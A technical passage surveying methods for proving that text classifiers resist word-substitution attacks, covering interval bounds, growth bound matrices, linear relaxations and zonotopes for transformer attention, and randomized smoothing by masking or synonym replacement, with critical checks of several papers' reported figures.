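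Certification was also fast, taking 5 seconds for the robustly trained CNN on the 1,000 reviews, whereas the genetic attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long in robust training as in normal training.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

The robustly trained CNN classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 89% for the normally trained one. If errors on altered and unaltered reviews are equally harmful, and attacks succeed as often as the genetic search did, the robust CNN makes fewer errors overall once attackers have altered more than about 11% of the reviews. Few operators face that many attacks, but the robust CNN can still be the better choice if an error on an altered review does far more harm than one on an unaltered review, as it might when the classification triggers a large trade.

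The robust CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, less than the normal CNN achieved on reviews it had never seen, so overfitting to the training examples doesn't explain its lower accuracy. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. If tighter bounds do help, part of the eight-point loss comes from the proof method, because the network lost useful calculations merely because their interval limits were wide.

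This qualifies the complaint that interval bounds are too conservative. In the trained CNN, they left less than 1% of reviews undecided, and their conservatism showed up instead as a drop in clean accuracy.

The remaining errors were mostly on reviews that the model had classified with low confidence before the attack. When the genetic attack succeeded against the robust CNN, the model had been more than 70% confident in its original prediction in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN. Attacks on the robust CNN either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Robust training had nearly eliminated the flips that build up from many small shifts, like the one in the three-word review.

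### Words outside the sets

Training a classifier this way rewards it for relying on words that the attacker isn't allowed to change. Jia and colleagues noticed that words missing from their synonym source's vocabulary would never have replacements, so a model could raise its certified accuracy by basing its predictions on them. They therefore deleted all such words from the reviews before classification.

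But the same incentive probably remains for the many vocabulary words that have no neighbours. Jia and colleagues kept those words but did not measure how much the trained models depended on them. An attacker with a larger list of synonyms could replace them, so anyone who trains a classifier with interval bounds should also test it with replacements from another source.

The method extends to other alterations only if someone can find interval bounds that contain them. Jia and colleagues say it could in principle cover typos, though a word has more misspellings than synonyms, and they leave inserted and deleted words to future work. Bouri and Saoud describe ARC, a later method for LSTMs that covers a wider range of alterations defined by a program. They say its performance drops sharply when it must allow for more than two substitutions.

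### Limiting the derivatives

Interval bounds follow a particular review through the network. Another approach limits how strongly the network can react to any change in its input, and uses that limit for every review. Bouri and Saoud proposed Growth Bound Matrices (GBM) for this purpose in 2025. Let Fᵢ be output i of a network or of one of its layers. A growth bound matrix M satisfies

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input x in the permitted region

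If the input then changes by δ, the output changes by no more than

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|

For the additive classifier, every derivative is 1. The three replacements shift the input by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, so the margin can fall by at most 1.8, from 1.7 to −0.1. This is the same limit as before, and it is again exact.

Training makes the network less sensitive by minimising (1 − β) times the ordinary loss plus β times the sum of all the entries of M. ART, the training method for BERT in the previous section, uses the same idea for attention layers. M is easy to compute for a CNN with ReLU, where Mᵢⱼ is the largest absolute weight through which input j can affect output i. For an LSTM, the program has to bound a longer expression over the whole range of inputs. Bouri and Saoud also derive a matrix for S4, a network that processes a text through a running internal state.

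As intended, the penalty reduced the sum of the entries, from 10,475 to 4,010 for the CNN and from 96.5 to 45.3 for the bidirectional LSTM. Training was also faster than with interval bounds. A pass through IMDB took 25 seconds instead of 4 minutes 53 seconds for the LSTM, and 2 seconds instead of 5 for the CNN. Interval bounds are therefore slow mainly for networks that read word by word.

### An attack result presented as a certificate

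Bouri and Saoud say that GBM reaches 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points more than interval bounds. Both numbers match their results for the bidirectional LSTM under a particle swarm attack, 84.3% with GBM and 67.6% with interval bounds. Those results are accuracies under attack, which give an upper bound on robust accuracy, rather than the share of reviews with a proof, which would give a lower bound.

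Their own results also show why the difference matters. Under the PWWS attack, the same LSTM classified only 76.8% of the reviews correctly. If both attacks kept to the words that the certificate was supposed to cover, a certified accuracy of 84.3% would be impossible. (Bouri and Saoud set a limit of eight neighbours per word, but also describe the attacks as drawing on their usual sources of synonyms, so it is unclear which words each attack could use.)

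The inequality for M could produce certificates. For each review, a program would bound the derivatives of the margin, multiply each bound by the largest shift that a permitted word can cause in that coordinate, and check that the sum of the products is smaller than the margin. Bouri and Saoud don't report how many reviews pass such a test, but probably few would. In their CNN, each output depends on the group of three to five words with the strongest response. But because any group could be the strongest, M has entries for every word in the text, and the sum includes the shifts of all of them. For a review of 200 words, the sum could be 40 or more times too large. Interval bounds avoid this by computing a separate range for each group.

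For the LSTM, Bouri and Saoud compute M only for the last step in each direction. The state entering that step depends on all the earlier words. A limit on how much the last step's output can change with its inputs doesn't limit how far the earlier words can have moved that state, so certifying the review requires a further calculation.

A result for BERT has a similar gap. With GBM, accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews was 90.6% under TextFooler, against 10.3% for ordinary BERT. However, GBM has no formula for attention, and Bouri and Saoud describe using BERT with fixed weights as the embedding layer of a smaller network. The matrix then limits how much changes in BERT's output affect that network, but not how much a synonym can change BERT's output. The 90.6% may reflect real robustness and would be worth testing with an adaptive attack, but the method does not prove it.

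### Adding the second derivative

In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extended the method to curvature, which measures how fast the derivatives themselves change. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, T, satisfies

|∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ

and they combine it with the matrix M to get

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

The training loss penalises the entries of both M and T. The second term involves pairs of inputs, and Bouri and colleagues argue that controlling it should help against attacks that exploit interactions between replacements, which is plausible for training. For the same M, however, the new limit is at least as wide as the GBM limit, because it equals that limit plus a second term that is never negative. The formula therefore can't yield the tighter guarantees they also claim.

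The second derivative could tighten the limit if the first term used the actual derivative at x instead of its maximum over the region. For F(x) = x² at x = 0, with inputs between −1 and 1, the largest possible change is 1. The derivative reaches 2 at the edges, so GBM gives a limit of 2. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, which adds 1, so the S-GBT formula gives 3. The derivative at x = 0 is 0, so using it in the first term gives 0 + 1 = 1, which is exact. But this version requires a smooth function. A CNN that keeps only the maximum response, as theirs does, has a kink wherever a different group of words starts to produce the strongest response.

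Bouri and colleagues report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions sorted into ten topics, which they say is 23.4 points better than GBM. This figure again comes from an attack. It is the accuracy of their CNN under the particle swarm attack, counting only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model classified 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack was about 57% of all texts.

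The figures for GBM and interval bounds in the comparison are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts as a random sample and doesn't mention leaving any out. The result for interval bounds supports the reading that these figures cover all the sampled texts. The CNN's 75.9% accuracy under attack is close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured on all texts. If the 75.9% covered only correctly classified texts, it would equal about 62% of all texts. The table below therefore also gives S-GBT's results as a share of all IMDB reviews, calculated by multiplying the reported accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

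| Training | Model | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under genetic attack | Under particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | CNN | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| GBM | CNN | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| S-GBT, as reported | CNN | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| S-GBT, all reviews | CNN | 79.4% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| Interval bounds | LSTM | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
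| GBM | LSTM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| S-GBT, as reported | LSTM | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| S-GBT, all reviews | LSTM | 88.4% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 81.7% |

On this basis, S-GBT does worse than GBM in every column. For the CNN, it also does worse than interval bounds and has lower clean accuracy. The problem is visible in the reported figures, where the CNN appears to be more accurate under all three attacks than on unaltered reviews.

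GBM looks more promising. Its CNN matches the one trained with interval bounds under the two most damaging attacks and is 8.5 points more accurate on unaltered reviews. But its accuracy varies by eight points with the choice of attack, so another attack might lower it further. The accuracy of the CNN trained with interval bounds hardly varies, as expected if the attacks have already found nearly all the reviews that can be flipped. Jia and colleagues could confirm this for their own CNN with a proof. An operator who wants high accuracy and does not need a guarantee could reasonably try GBM and test it as an uncertified defence.

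S-GBT exists only for LSTMs and CNNs. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that it has no effect on a CNN with ReLU, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so they use tanh instead. Applying it to BERT would require bounds on the second derivatives of attention, where every weight depends on every word in the review.

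## Proving robustness for a transformer's attention layers

Interval bounds work well for small networks trained with them, but they prove almost nothing about a transformer trained in the ordinary way. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the certified radius, which is how far one word's embedding can move in any direction before the proof fails. The proof covers every vector within that radius, including vectors that don't correspond to any word. With interval bounds, the radius was about 0.0003 for a one-layer transformer, and each further layer made it hundreds of times smaller. The nearest word that changed the classification was 0.6 to 1.1 away on average.

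### Why attention is hard to bound

An ordinary layer multiplies its varying inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies varying numbers together. If an attacker replaces the word "film", its query, key and value all change. Both numbers may therefore change in every query-key product, every division in the softmax, and every product of an attention weight and a value.

The second difficulty is that every position depends on every other. After one attention layer, the vector at "film" depends on every word in the review. A program that traces each number back through the network has to record how each position depends on every position in an earlier layer. For each pair of layers it compares, there are 1,024 pairs of positions in a 32-word text and 40,000 in a 200-word text.

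### From intervals to lines and planes

Shi and colleagues use linear relaxation, which encloses a number between two linear functions of the embeddings that the attacker can change, whereas an interval encloses it between two constants. The program can then track which numbers depend on the same word, so x − x, which interval arithmetic put between −0.9 and 0.9 in the previous section, cancels to zero.

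Linear layers need no approximation. The program bounds each curved function of one variable between two straight lines. For example, if an attention score s lies in [0, 1], the line 1 + 1.72s through the endpoints lies above eˢ, and the tangent at the midpoint, 0.82 + 1.65s, lies below it. The lower line has to stay above zero because the softmax later divides by a sum of these exponentials.

A product of two varying numbers forms a curved surface, so the program needs planes. Suppose that a query coordinate q lies in [1, 3] and a key coordinate k in [−1, 2]. Interval arithmetic puts the product qk in [−3, 6]. The upper plane that Shi and colleagues use is

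2q + k − 2

It is valid because it exceeds qk by (q − 1)(2 − k), and neither factor is negative in this range.

The plane gives a tighter bound than the interval rule when q and k depend on the same change in the input. Suppose one word's embedding shifts by t, between −1 and 1, with q = 2 + t and k = 0.5 − 1.5t. Both still cover their full ranges, but q is highest when k is lowest, so their product never exceeds about 2.04. The interval rule still gives an upper bound of 6. Substituting the expressions for q and k into the plane's equation gives 2.5 + 0.5t, which is at most 3.

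At the end of the network, the program has a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the margin. Over a ball of radius ε around the original embedding x₀, its lowest value is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. If this is above zero, no vector in the ball flips the verdict. The planes themselves depend on ε, so the program repeats the calculation for different radii to find the largest one it can certify.

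The program can carry linear functions forward through the network, or start at a later layer and substitute backward, which gives tighter limits but takes longer. Shi and colleagues go forward through the attention layers and backward through the rest. In a test on small models and SST sentences, this combination took 24 seconds and gave an average radius of 0.439. Going backward throughout gave the same radius but took 179 seconds, while going forward throughout took 13 seconds and gave a radius of 0.366.

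### What the linear bounds certified

The table gives average certified radii for a change to one word. The last column is the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that flips the prediction, which Shi and colleagues found by trying every word.

| Dataset | Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
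| SST | 2 | 0.0000004 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Linear bounds are clearly better, but they also get worse with depth. On Yelp, the certified radius in the one-layer model is about half the distance to a word that changes the classification. In the three-layer model, it is 7% of that distance. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, because a vector between two words may change the classification at a shorter distance than any real word does.

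When two words could change at once, the radius for each fell by roughly half, for example to 0.083 in the three-layer SST model. This is probably because each additional word in the formula above subtracts its own ε‖a‖ from the same margin.

The experiments were small, with each average taken over ten correctly classified texts of at most 32 words, or 16 when two words could change. Shi and colleagues trained the models from scratch, with four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. They left out BERT because it was too hard to bound tightly. They also changed layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside each layer, by removing the division by the standard deviation because it loosened the bounds. The certified models are therefore not quite standard transformers, although their accuracy remained comparable.

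The radii can also show which words a prediction depends on. Shi and colleagues compared them with human sentiment ratings for 100 SST sentences, scoring each word from 0 for neutral to 2 for very positive or very negative. The words with the smallest radii relative to their embedding lengths averaged 0.57, and those with the largest averaged 0.01. Using gradients to choose the most and least important words gave averages of 0.47 and 0.40, so gradients were much worse at identifying unimportant words.

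### Zonotopes

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a method that keeps track of shared causes using a different shape, the zonotope. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. In the example, q = 2 + t and k = 0.5 − 1.5t already have this form, with t as the shared unknown.

Sums of such expressions are exact. A product leaves a squared term that no longer fits the form:

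qk = 1 − 2.5t − 1.5t²

Since t² lies between 0 and 1, the last term lies between −1.5 and 0. The program can write it as −0.75 + 0.75u, where u is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The product becomes 0.25 − 2.5t + 0.75u and lies in [−3, 3.5]. The lower limit is exact here, and the upper limit is much tighter than the 6 obtained with intervals.

Every product can add an unknown, and attention contains many products. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) mention two techniques that make DeepT faster and more precise. One reduces the number of unknowns, and the other uses the fact that the softmax weights sum to 1, which interval bounds ignore. DeepT's zonotopes are also "multi-norm", so they can represent round balls as well as shapes with flat sides.

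### Mixing two planes

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues published a refinement of the linear bounds called BuFFeT. It starts from the observation that the product in the example has a second valid upper plane:

−q + 3k + 3

The second plane exceeds qk by (3 − q)(k + 1). At q = 2.5 and k = 0, qk is 0, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives 0.5. At q = 1.5 and k = 1, the first plane is closer, since qk is 1.5, the first plane gives 2 and the second gives 4.5.

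Shi and colleagues always use the first plane. They proved that no other plane has a smaller average error over the rectangle of possible values, but the second plane also exceeds the product by the same average of 1.5. Which one is better depends on how q and k vary together and what later layers do with the result. Taking the lower of the two planes at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound would have a fold, and the number of cases would grow exponentially as the program carried the folds through the network.

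BuFFeT uses a weighted average of the planes, with a weight α between 0 and 1 for the second. Any average of two valid upper planes is also valid. In the example where a shift t moves both numbers, the average is

2.5 + (0.5 − 6α)t

With α = 1/12, the terms in t cancel and the limit is 2.5, which is lower than either plane gives alone.

| Method | Upper limit on qk when t lies in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
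| Interval | 6 |
| Zonotope, as calculated above | 3.5 |
| First plane | 3 |
| Second plane | 8 |
| Best mix of the planes | 2.5 |
| True maximum | 2.04 |

The faster of BuFFeT's two versions uses a rule to pick one of the planes for each product. It computes the range of the difference between the planes and chooses according to which end is further from zero. With the formulas that Liu and colleagues print, however, the two ends are always equally far from zero, like −6 and 6 in the example. The program may use narrower limits or a fixed way to break ties, which anyone reimplementing the rule would need to check.

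The slow version starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to raise the lower bound on the final margin. It can stop as soon as the bound is positive. In one Yelp example, Shi and colleagues' method could not certify the text, while BuFFeT succeeded after about 800 steps.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models, five trained on SST and five on Yelp. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers. The other two used TinyBERT, a four-layer relative of BERT and the only architecture tested that comes from pretrained language models. Each model had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400, and each task allowed a change to a single word.

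On individual tasks, the slow version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the baseline's for the six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. The fast version's radii were up to 1.8 times as large at six layers. With one layer, all three methods performed similarly. The slow version did worse than the baseline on one task, but also trying the baseline's planes and keeping the better result could avoid this.

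On SST, the slow version averaged 974 seconds per task for the six-layer model, compared with 11 for the baseline and 13 for the fast version. Checking each word of a 30-word text separately would take the slow version about eight hours, and the certificates would still not cover two simultaneous replacements.

### What better planes cannot repair

Even the best mix in the example exceeds the true maximum by 0.46. A network contains many such operations, and a bound that treats them one at a time adds up their worst errors, even if no single input causes them all. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) analyses this loss of precision for the nonlinear part of a calculation. For a single layer, Ataei proves a lower bound on the loss that holds for any choice of slopes.

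Layer normalisation is an extreme case. In GPT-2 small, a text-generating transformer whose vectors have 768 numbers, bounding the variance one coordinate at a time overestimates its curved part by a factor of 767. This helps explain why Shi and colleagues removed the variance from their models. Liu and colleagues also removed it from their standard transformers.

Ataei also tested linear bounds on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. The test allowed the vectors of five tokens to move by a given percentage of their length, after the normalisation that precedes the head. The table shows how far each method overestimated the worst output, as a share of the range over which the output could move. CROWN is the kind of linear bound that Shi and colleagues adapted to transformers, and α-CROWN optimises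 its slopes.

| Movement of each token | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

When the tokens move by 1%, the typical error of CROWN is more than twice the entire range of the output. This happens within a single head, before the error passes through any further layers. (The true worst case is unknown here, so Ataei measured against the worst input that a search could find.)

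Raising the number of optimisation steps from 20 to 500 changed α-CROWN's typical disadvantage against Ataei's method by less than 0.1%. This is consistent with the gains from BuFFeT, which adjusts the planes for individual products and covers whole networks. But it casts doubt on whether better planes alone will be enough to prove robustness for a model as deep as BERT.

Ataei's method keeps the products of all the varying quantities together in one large matrix, which preserves the link between the positions a head attends to and the values at those positions. The error shrinks with the square of the permitted movement, so halving the movement cuts the error to about a quarter. The method took a median of 22 seconds per head with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen, whereas CROWN took about 0.02 seconds with five. It bounds only a single head, not a classifier's prediction.

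### Exact answers for lists and for sparsemax

Ataei proves that finding the exact worst output of an attention head is NP-hard, even with just two tokens, if the query and a key both vary within boxes. No known fast method always solves the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no fast method can always approximate the worst output to within 0.5% of the output's range once the attention scores can vary by a fixed amount.

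A list of permitted words makes the problem easy, although the number of combinations is enormous. A head's output is a weighted average of values. To find out whether it can fall to some threshold λ, the program checks whether

Σ wⱼ(hⱼ − λ) ≤ 0

is possible, where wⱼ is the exponential of the score at position j and hⱼ is the value there, measured along one chosen direction. If the word that supplies the query stays fixed, each position contributes its own term, and the program can choose the lowest term at each position independently.

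Suppose the head is computing its output at "film", which has w = 1 and h = −0.2. The other words have these invented figures:

| Word | w | h |
|---|---|---|
| gripping | 3 | 1 |
| engrossing | 1 | 0.4 |
| well-made | 2 | 0.5 |
| well-crafted | 1 | 0 |

For λ = 0.1, the lowest terms are 0.3 for "engrossing" and −0.1 for "well-crafted", and "film" contributes −0.3. The sum is −0.1, so some text brings the output down to 0.1. For λ = 0.05, the lowest sum is 0.05, so no text brings the output that low. Testing values of λ between these two gives the exact minimum, about 0.067.

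If "film" can change too, the program repeats this for each permitted replacement, because changing the query changes all the scores. For a 200-word text with nine choices per word, it must check about 16,000 terms per threshold instead of 9²⁰⁰ texts.

The result applies to substitution sets only where each position still has its own list of words. After the first attention layer, every vector depends on all the words, so the choices at different positions are no longer independent. The result therefore doesn't apply to the next layer, and an exact answer for one head doesn't certify the classifier.

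Another way to get exact answers is to change the network, as Liao and colleagues do by replacing softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax also turns scores into weights that sum to 1, but it is piecewise linear and can give a position a weight of exactly zero. For two scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. A general-purpose optimisation program can represent the linear pieces with yes-or-no variables and search for the smallest input change that flips the verdict.

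This method was tested on a system that warns drivers who are leaving their lane, not on text. The sparsemax transformers tended to be less robust than simpler networks of similar size, though they were generally more accurate. The method is unlikely to suit long reviews as it stands, because it sorts the attention scores using a table of yes-or-no variables with one row and one column per token. For 32 tokens, that makes 1,024 variables for each position, or 32,768 for each attention head.

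### Whether the certified radius reaches a synonym

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how many words lie within their certified radii. Liu and colleagues concede that a ball of such a radius may contain few meaningful words and that this limits the practical value of their results for text. If the ball contains only the original word, the certificate covers no substitutions.

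Going by the distances in the table of linear bounds, a synonym in the three-layer Yelp model would have to be about 15 times closer than the nearest word that flips the verdict to fall within the certified radius. Some synonyms may be that close, but this can't be assumed. It remains unclear even with the improvement from BuFFeT, which measures distance by adding up the changes in all coordinates. By that measure, Shi and colleagues certified 2% of the distance to a harmful word in the same model, and multiplying the radius by 3.6 would raise this to about 7%.

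An operator can check whether the radius covers a word's permitted replacements by measuring the distance from the word to each of them. But no proof is needed when only one word can change. A 32-word text with eight replacements per word has only 256 such variants, and running the classifier on all of them gives an exact answer within seconds. The 1,400 single-word tasks work well for comparing the precision of two proof methods, but the proofs help against word substitution only when several words can change at once.

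A ball is also an inefficient way to enclose a synonym. Suppose the linear lower bound on the margin has a slope of 0.1 in each of 256 coordinates, and a synonym lies at distance 1 from the original word, higher by 1/16 in half the coordinates and lower by 1/16 in the rest. Substituting the synonym leaves the bound unchanged because the differences cancel. But a ball around the original word that is large enough to contain the synonym lowers the bound by 1.6, because it also contains a vector that is lower in every coordinate. The smallest box containing both words lowers it by 0.8.

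Liu and colleagues suggest combining their method with such boxes. Linear bounds also allow a closer fit. Once the program has a linear function that stays below the margin for all permitted texts, it can insert the embedding of each listed word and take the lowest result at every position:

b + Σᵢ min aᵢ·e(w), over all words w in S(x,i)

This applies the first section's shortcut for the additive classifier to a lower limit on the transformer's margin, and it covers every combination in the perturbation space. If the attacker may change only five words, the program subtracts only the five largest drops. The planes inside the network must still be valid for all the listed words, so they become loose if the synonyms are far apart.

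All these methods also assume a fixed number of positions, but BERT may split a replacement into more tokens than the original word. An operator would have to use a model with whole-word tokens, as Jia and colleagues did for their networks, or leave such replacements out of the substitution sets. If they were left out, the certificate would not cover attacks that use them.

### Training a transformer for its proof

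Jia and colleagues got useful interval bounds only by training on them, and the same idea can be applied to linear bounds. The lower bound on the margin depends on the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to raise it, just as BuFFeT adjusts α while the weights stay fixed. For word substitution, the worst-case loss would use the listed word that gives the lowest bound at each position, instead of the worst point in a ball.

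Software for computing such bounds already exists. Ataei ran CROWN and α-CROWN with auto_LiRPA, a library connected with *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* by Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020).

Computing time is an obstacle for deeper models. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the baseline took 11 seconds per SST text at six layers, including the search for the largest radius. Training doesn't require that search, but even if each text took a tenth of that time, processing the 67,349 SST training examples one by one would take about 21 hours per pass. Processing texts in parallel would shorten this, while the longer reviews in IMDB would make each calculation slower.

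Training a transformer to make its robustness easier to prove would probably reduce its accuracy on unaltered texts, as training with interval bounds did for the CNN. Ataei suggests adding a training penalty on the quantity that controls how tightly a head can be certified, but hasn't tested how much this would reduce accuracy.

### The size limit

The deepest transformer in the experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues had six layers, half as many as the standard BERT, and vectors of 512 numbers. The longest texts for which Shi and colleagues report certified radii had 32 words, while the average IMDB review is several times as long. Zonotopes or other methods may have worked on deeper models or longer texts.

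The certified models are also less accurate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, standard transformers classified 82.3% to 83.2% of SST texts correctly, and TinyBERT classified 80.9%. The smaller version of BERT classified 93.5% correctly. Replacing BERT with one of the certified models would therefore more than double the number of unaltered texts misclassified.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, like the standard BERT, but Ataei certified only single attention heads, with prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. No one has yet used this kind of calculation to trace the error through all 12 layers to the final classification. An operator who needs a certificate for a full-sized transformer has to use a method that treats the classifier as a black box, such as voting over its predictions on altered copies of the text.

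## Proving robustness by voting over randomly altered copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has an existing classifier label each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. An attacker who changes a few words affects only some of the copies, and a counting argument gives an upper bound on how many. If the winning label leads by more votes than the attacker can overturn, the text has a certificate. The calculation uses only the existing classifier's outputs, so it works for a full-sized BERT as well as for a small CNN.

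### Twenty words, four of them visible

Suppose a review has 20 words, and each copy hides 16 of them behind BERT's mask token, leaving 4 random words visible. There are 4,845 ways to choose the 4 words. If the attacker changes some words and a copy happens to hide all of them, that copy is identical to the corresponding copy of the original review and gets the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed word can switch their vote. For a text of h words with k visible and d changed, their share is

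Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. Suppose also that at least 90% of the copies of the original review vote "positive".

| Words changed | Copies that hide every change | Copies that show a change | "Positive" votes sure to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 3,060 | 36.8% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 2,380 | 50.9% | 39.1% |

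A majority still votes "positive" after any two changes, so the review has a certificate for two changes but not for three. No vote could certify three changes at this masking rate, because they could reduce even a unanimous vote to 49.1%. The certified radius is the largest number of changes that a certificate covers.

The certificate holds whichever words the attacker inserts, including synonyms, suggestions from BERT and misspellings such as "st*pid". It also works in both directions. If the received review is at most two changes from the original, the original is at most two changes from the received review, so an operator who certifies the received text knows that the original would get the same label. Nearest-neighbour substitution sets don't guarantee this symmetry.

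However, two arbitrary changes can also turn "the best film" into "the worst film", and a certified classifier has to give both the same label. On short texts, a large radius for arbitrary words is therefore partly a sign that the classifier's output doesn't depend enough on words that should affect it.

### From a sample of votes to a proven share

For the 20-word review, a program could classify all 4,845 copies and get the exact share of votes. Zeng and colleagues consider this infeasible even for 20 words, but they overcount the copies. There are 15,504 ways to mask 5 of 20 words, and they give 1,860,480 because they count the same five words once for every order. They are right about long reviews, where the program has to draw a sample because a review of 231 words with 23 visible has more than 10³⁰ possible copies.

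The certificate needs a lower limit on the true share of "positive" votes, which has to be estimated from a sample. If 4,550 of 5,000 random copies vote "positive", the observed share is 91%, and a standard formula for binomial counts (the Clopper-Pearson method) gives 95% confidence that the true share is at least 90.3%. That is enough to certify the example against two changes. With only 100 copies, the same 91% share gives a lower limit of about 85%. Two changes would reduce that to 48.2%, so the certificate fails.

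At a confidence level of 95%, the chance of a false certificate is at most 5% for each text. Raising the level to 99.9% reduces the lower limit for the 5,000 copies only slightly, from 90.3% to 89.7%, and the review keeps its certificate.

Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 copies to find the winning label and another 5,000 to certify it, so each certificate takes 6,000 classifications. An operator who wants only a label can use fewer copies, but the proof concerns the vote over all possible copies, which a small sample can get wrong. If an attack has reduced the winning label's share of that vote to 53.2%, a sample of 100 copies gives the wrong label about a quarter of the time, and a sample of 1,000 does so about 2% of the time.

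The certificate applies only to the voting system, not to the classifier inside it. An operator who certifies the vote but then sends incoming reviews directly to the classifier to save money has no certified protection. Voting over 1,000 copies of each review means 100 million classifications for 100,000 reviews a day. At an assumed 1,000 copies a second, one processor would need almost 28 hours to classify a day's reviews.

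### Random masks and the loss of sentiment

Zeng and colleagues tested their masking method, RanMASK, by fine-tuning RoBERTa on masked texts so that it could handle the missing words, then classifying 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives the vote's accuracy on unaltered texts and the median radius they report, counting misclassified texts as failures.

| Words masked | Accuracy on SST-2 | Median radius on SST-2 | Accuracy on AG News | Median radius on AG News |
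|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.2% | 1 | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 84.3% | 1 | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 49.6% | none | 91.1% | 5 |

Masking more words hides the attacker's changes more often, but it also hides words the classifier needs. On AG News the classifier has to recognise a topic, and almost any few words of a sports report are enough to identify it, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on one or two words. Masking 90% of a 20-word sentence leaves only two words, and at that rate accuracy on SST-2 fell to the level of guessing. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love", which is missing from most copies once the masking rate exceeds 50%.

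The radii in the table are probably too large, for two reasons. The first is an apparent counting error. With 40% of the words masked, any given word appears in 60% of the copies, so changing one word could overturn 60% of the votes, and the method can't certify even one change. Yet the reported median radius at this rate is 1 on both datasets. The procedure Zeng and colleagues published returns the first number of changes that fails the test instead of the last that passes. If their program does the same, every radius is one too high, and the headline results of five words on AG News and two on SST-2 should be four and one.

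The second reason concerns the size of the possible loss. The table for the 20-word review assumed that every copy showing a changed word had voted "positive" and would switch. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the share of those copies that had voted for the winning label. This is valid if β is right for the words the attacker picks. But they estimate β as an average over randomly chosen words, and in practice set it equal to the overall vote share.

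Suppose 80% of the copies vote "positive" and the attacker changes two words. With β = 0.8, the possible loss is 0.8 × 36.8% = 29.5%, which leaves 50.5%, still a majority, so the prediction is certified. But an attacker would choose to change words like "gripping" and "well-made", and copies that show either word probably vote "positive" more often than the average copy. If all of them do, the loss is the full 36.8%, which leaves 43.2%, too few for a certificate. The method therefore needs β = 1 to give a certificate that is valid for any choice of words, and the published version gives only an estimate for typical ones.

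### Random synonyms

A synonym keeps more of the meaning than a mask does. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word in each copy with a random word from a list of up to 100 of its neighbours. A second, shorter list for each word is the attacker's substitution set.

The proof relies on the overlap between the longer lists. Suppose the lists for "film" and "movie" have 98 of their 100 words in common. After random replacement, 98% of the copies look the same at that position whichever word the text contained. Now suppose a review has 30 words, each with a list that overlaps by 98% with that of its worst synonym. If the attacker replaces all 30, 0.98³⁰, or 54.5%, of the copies are unaffected. The attacker can overturn at most 45.5% of the votes, so a proven share of 96% is enough for a certificate that covers every position at once.

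Many swaps don't affect the vote. If a word's synonyms, their synonyms and so on form a group of fewer than 100 words, every word in the group has the same list, so the method in effect treats the group as a single word. Lists differ only among words in larger groups, where the method keeps some distinction between them.

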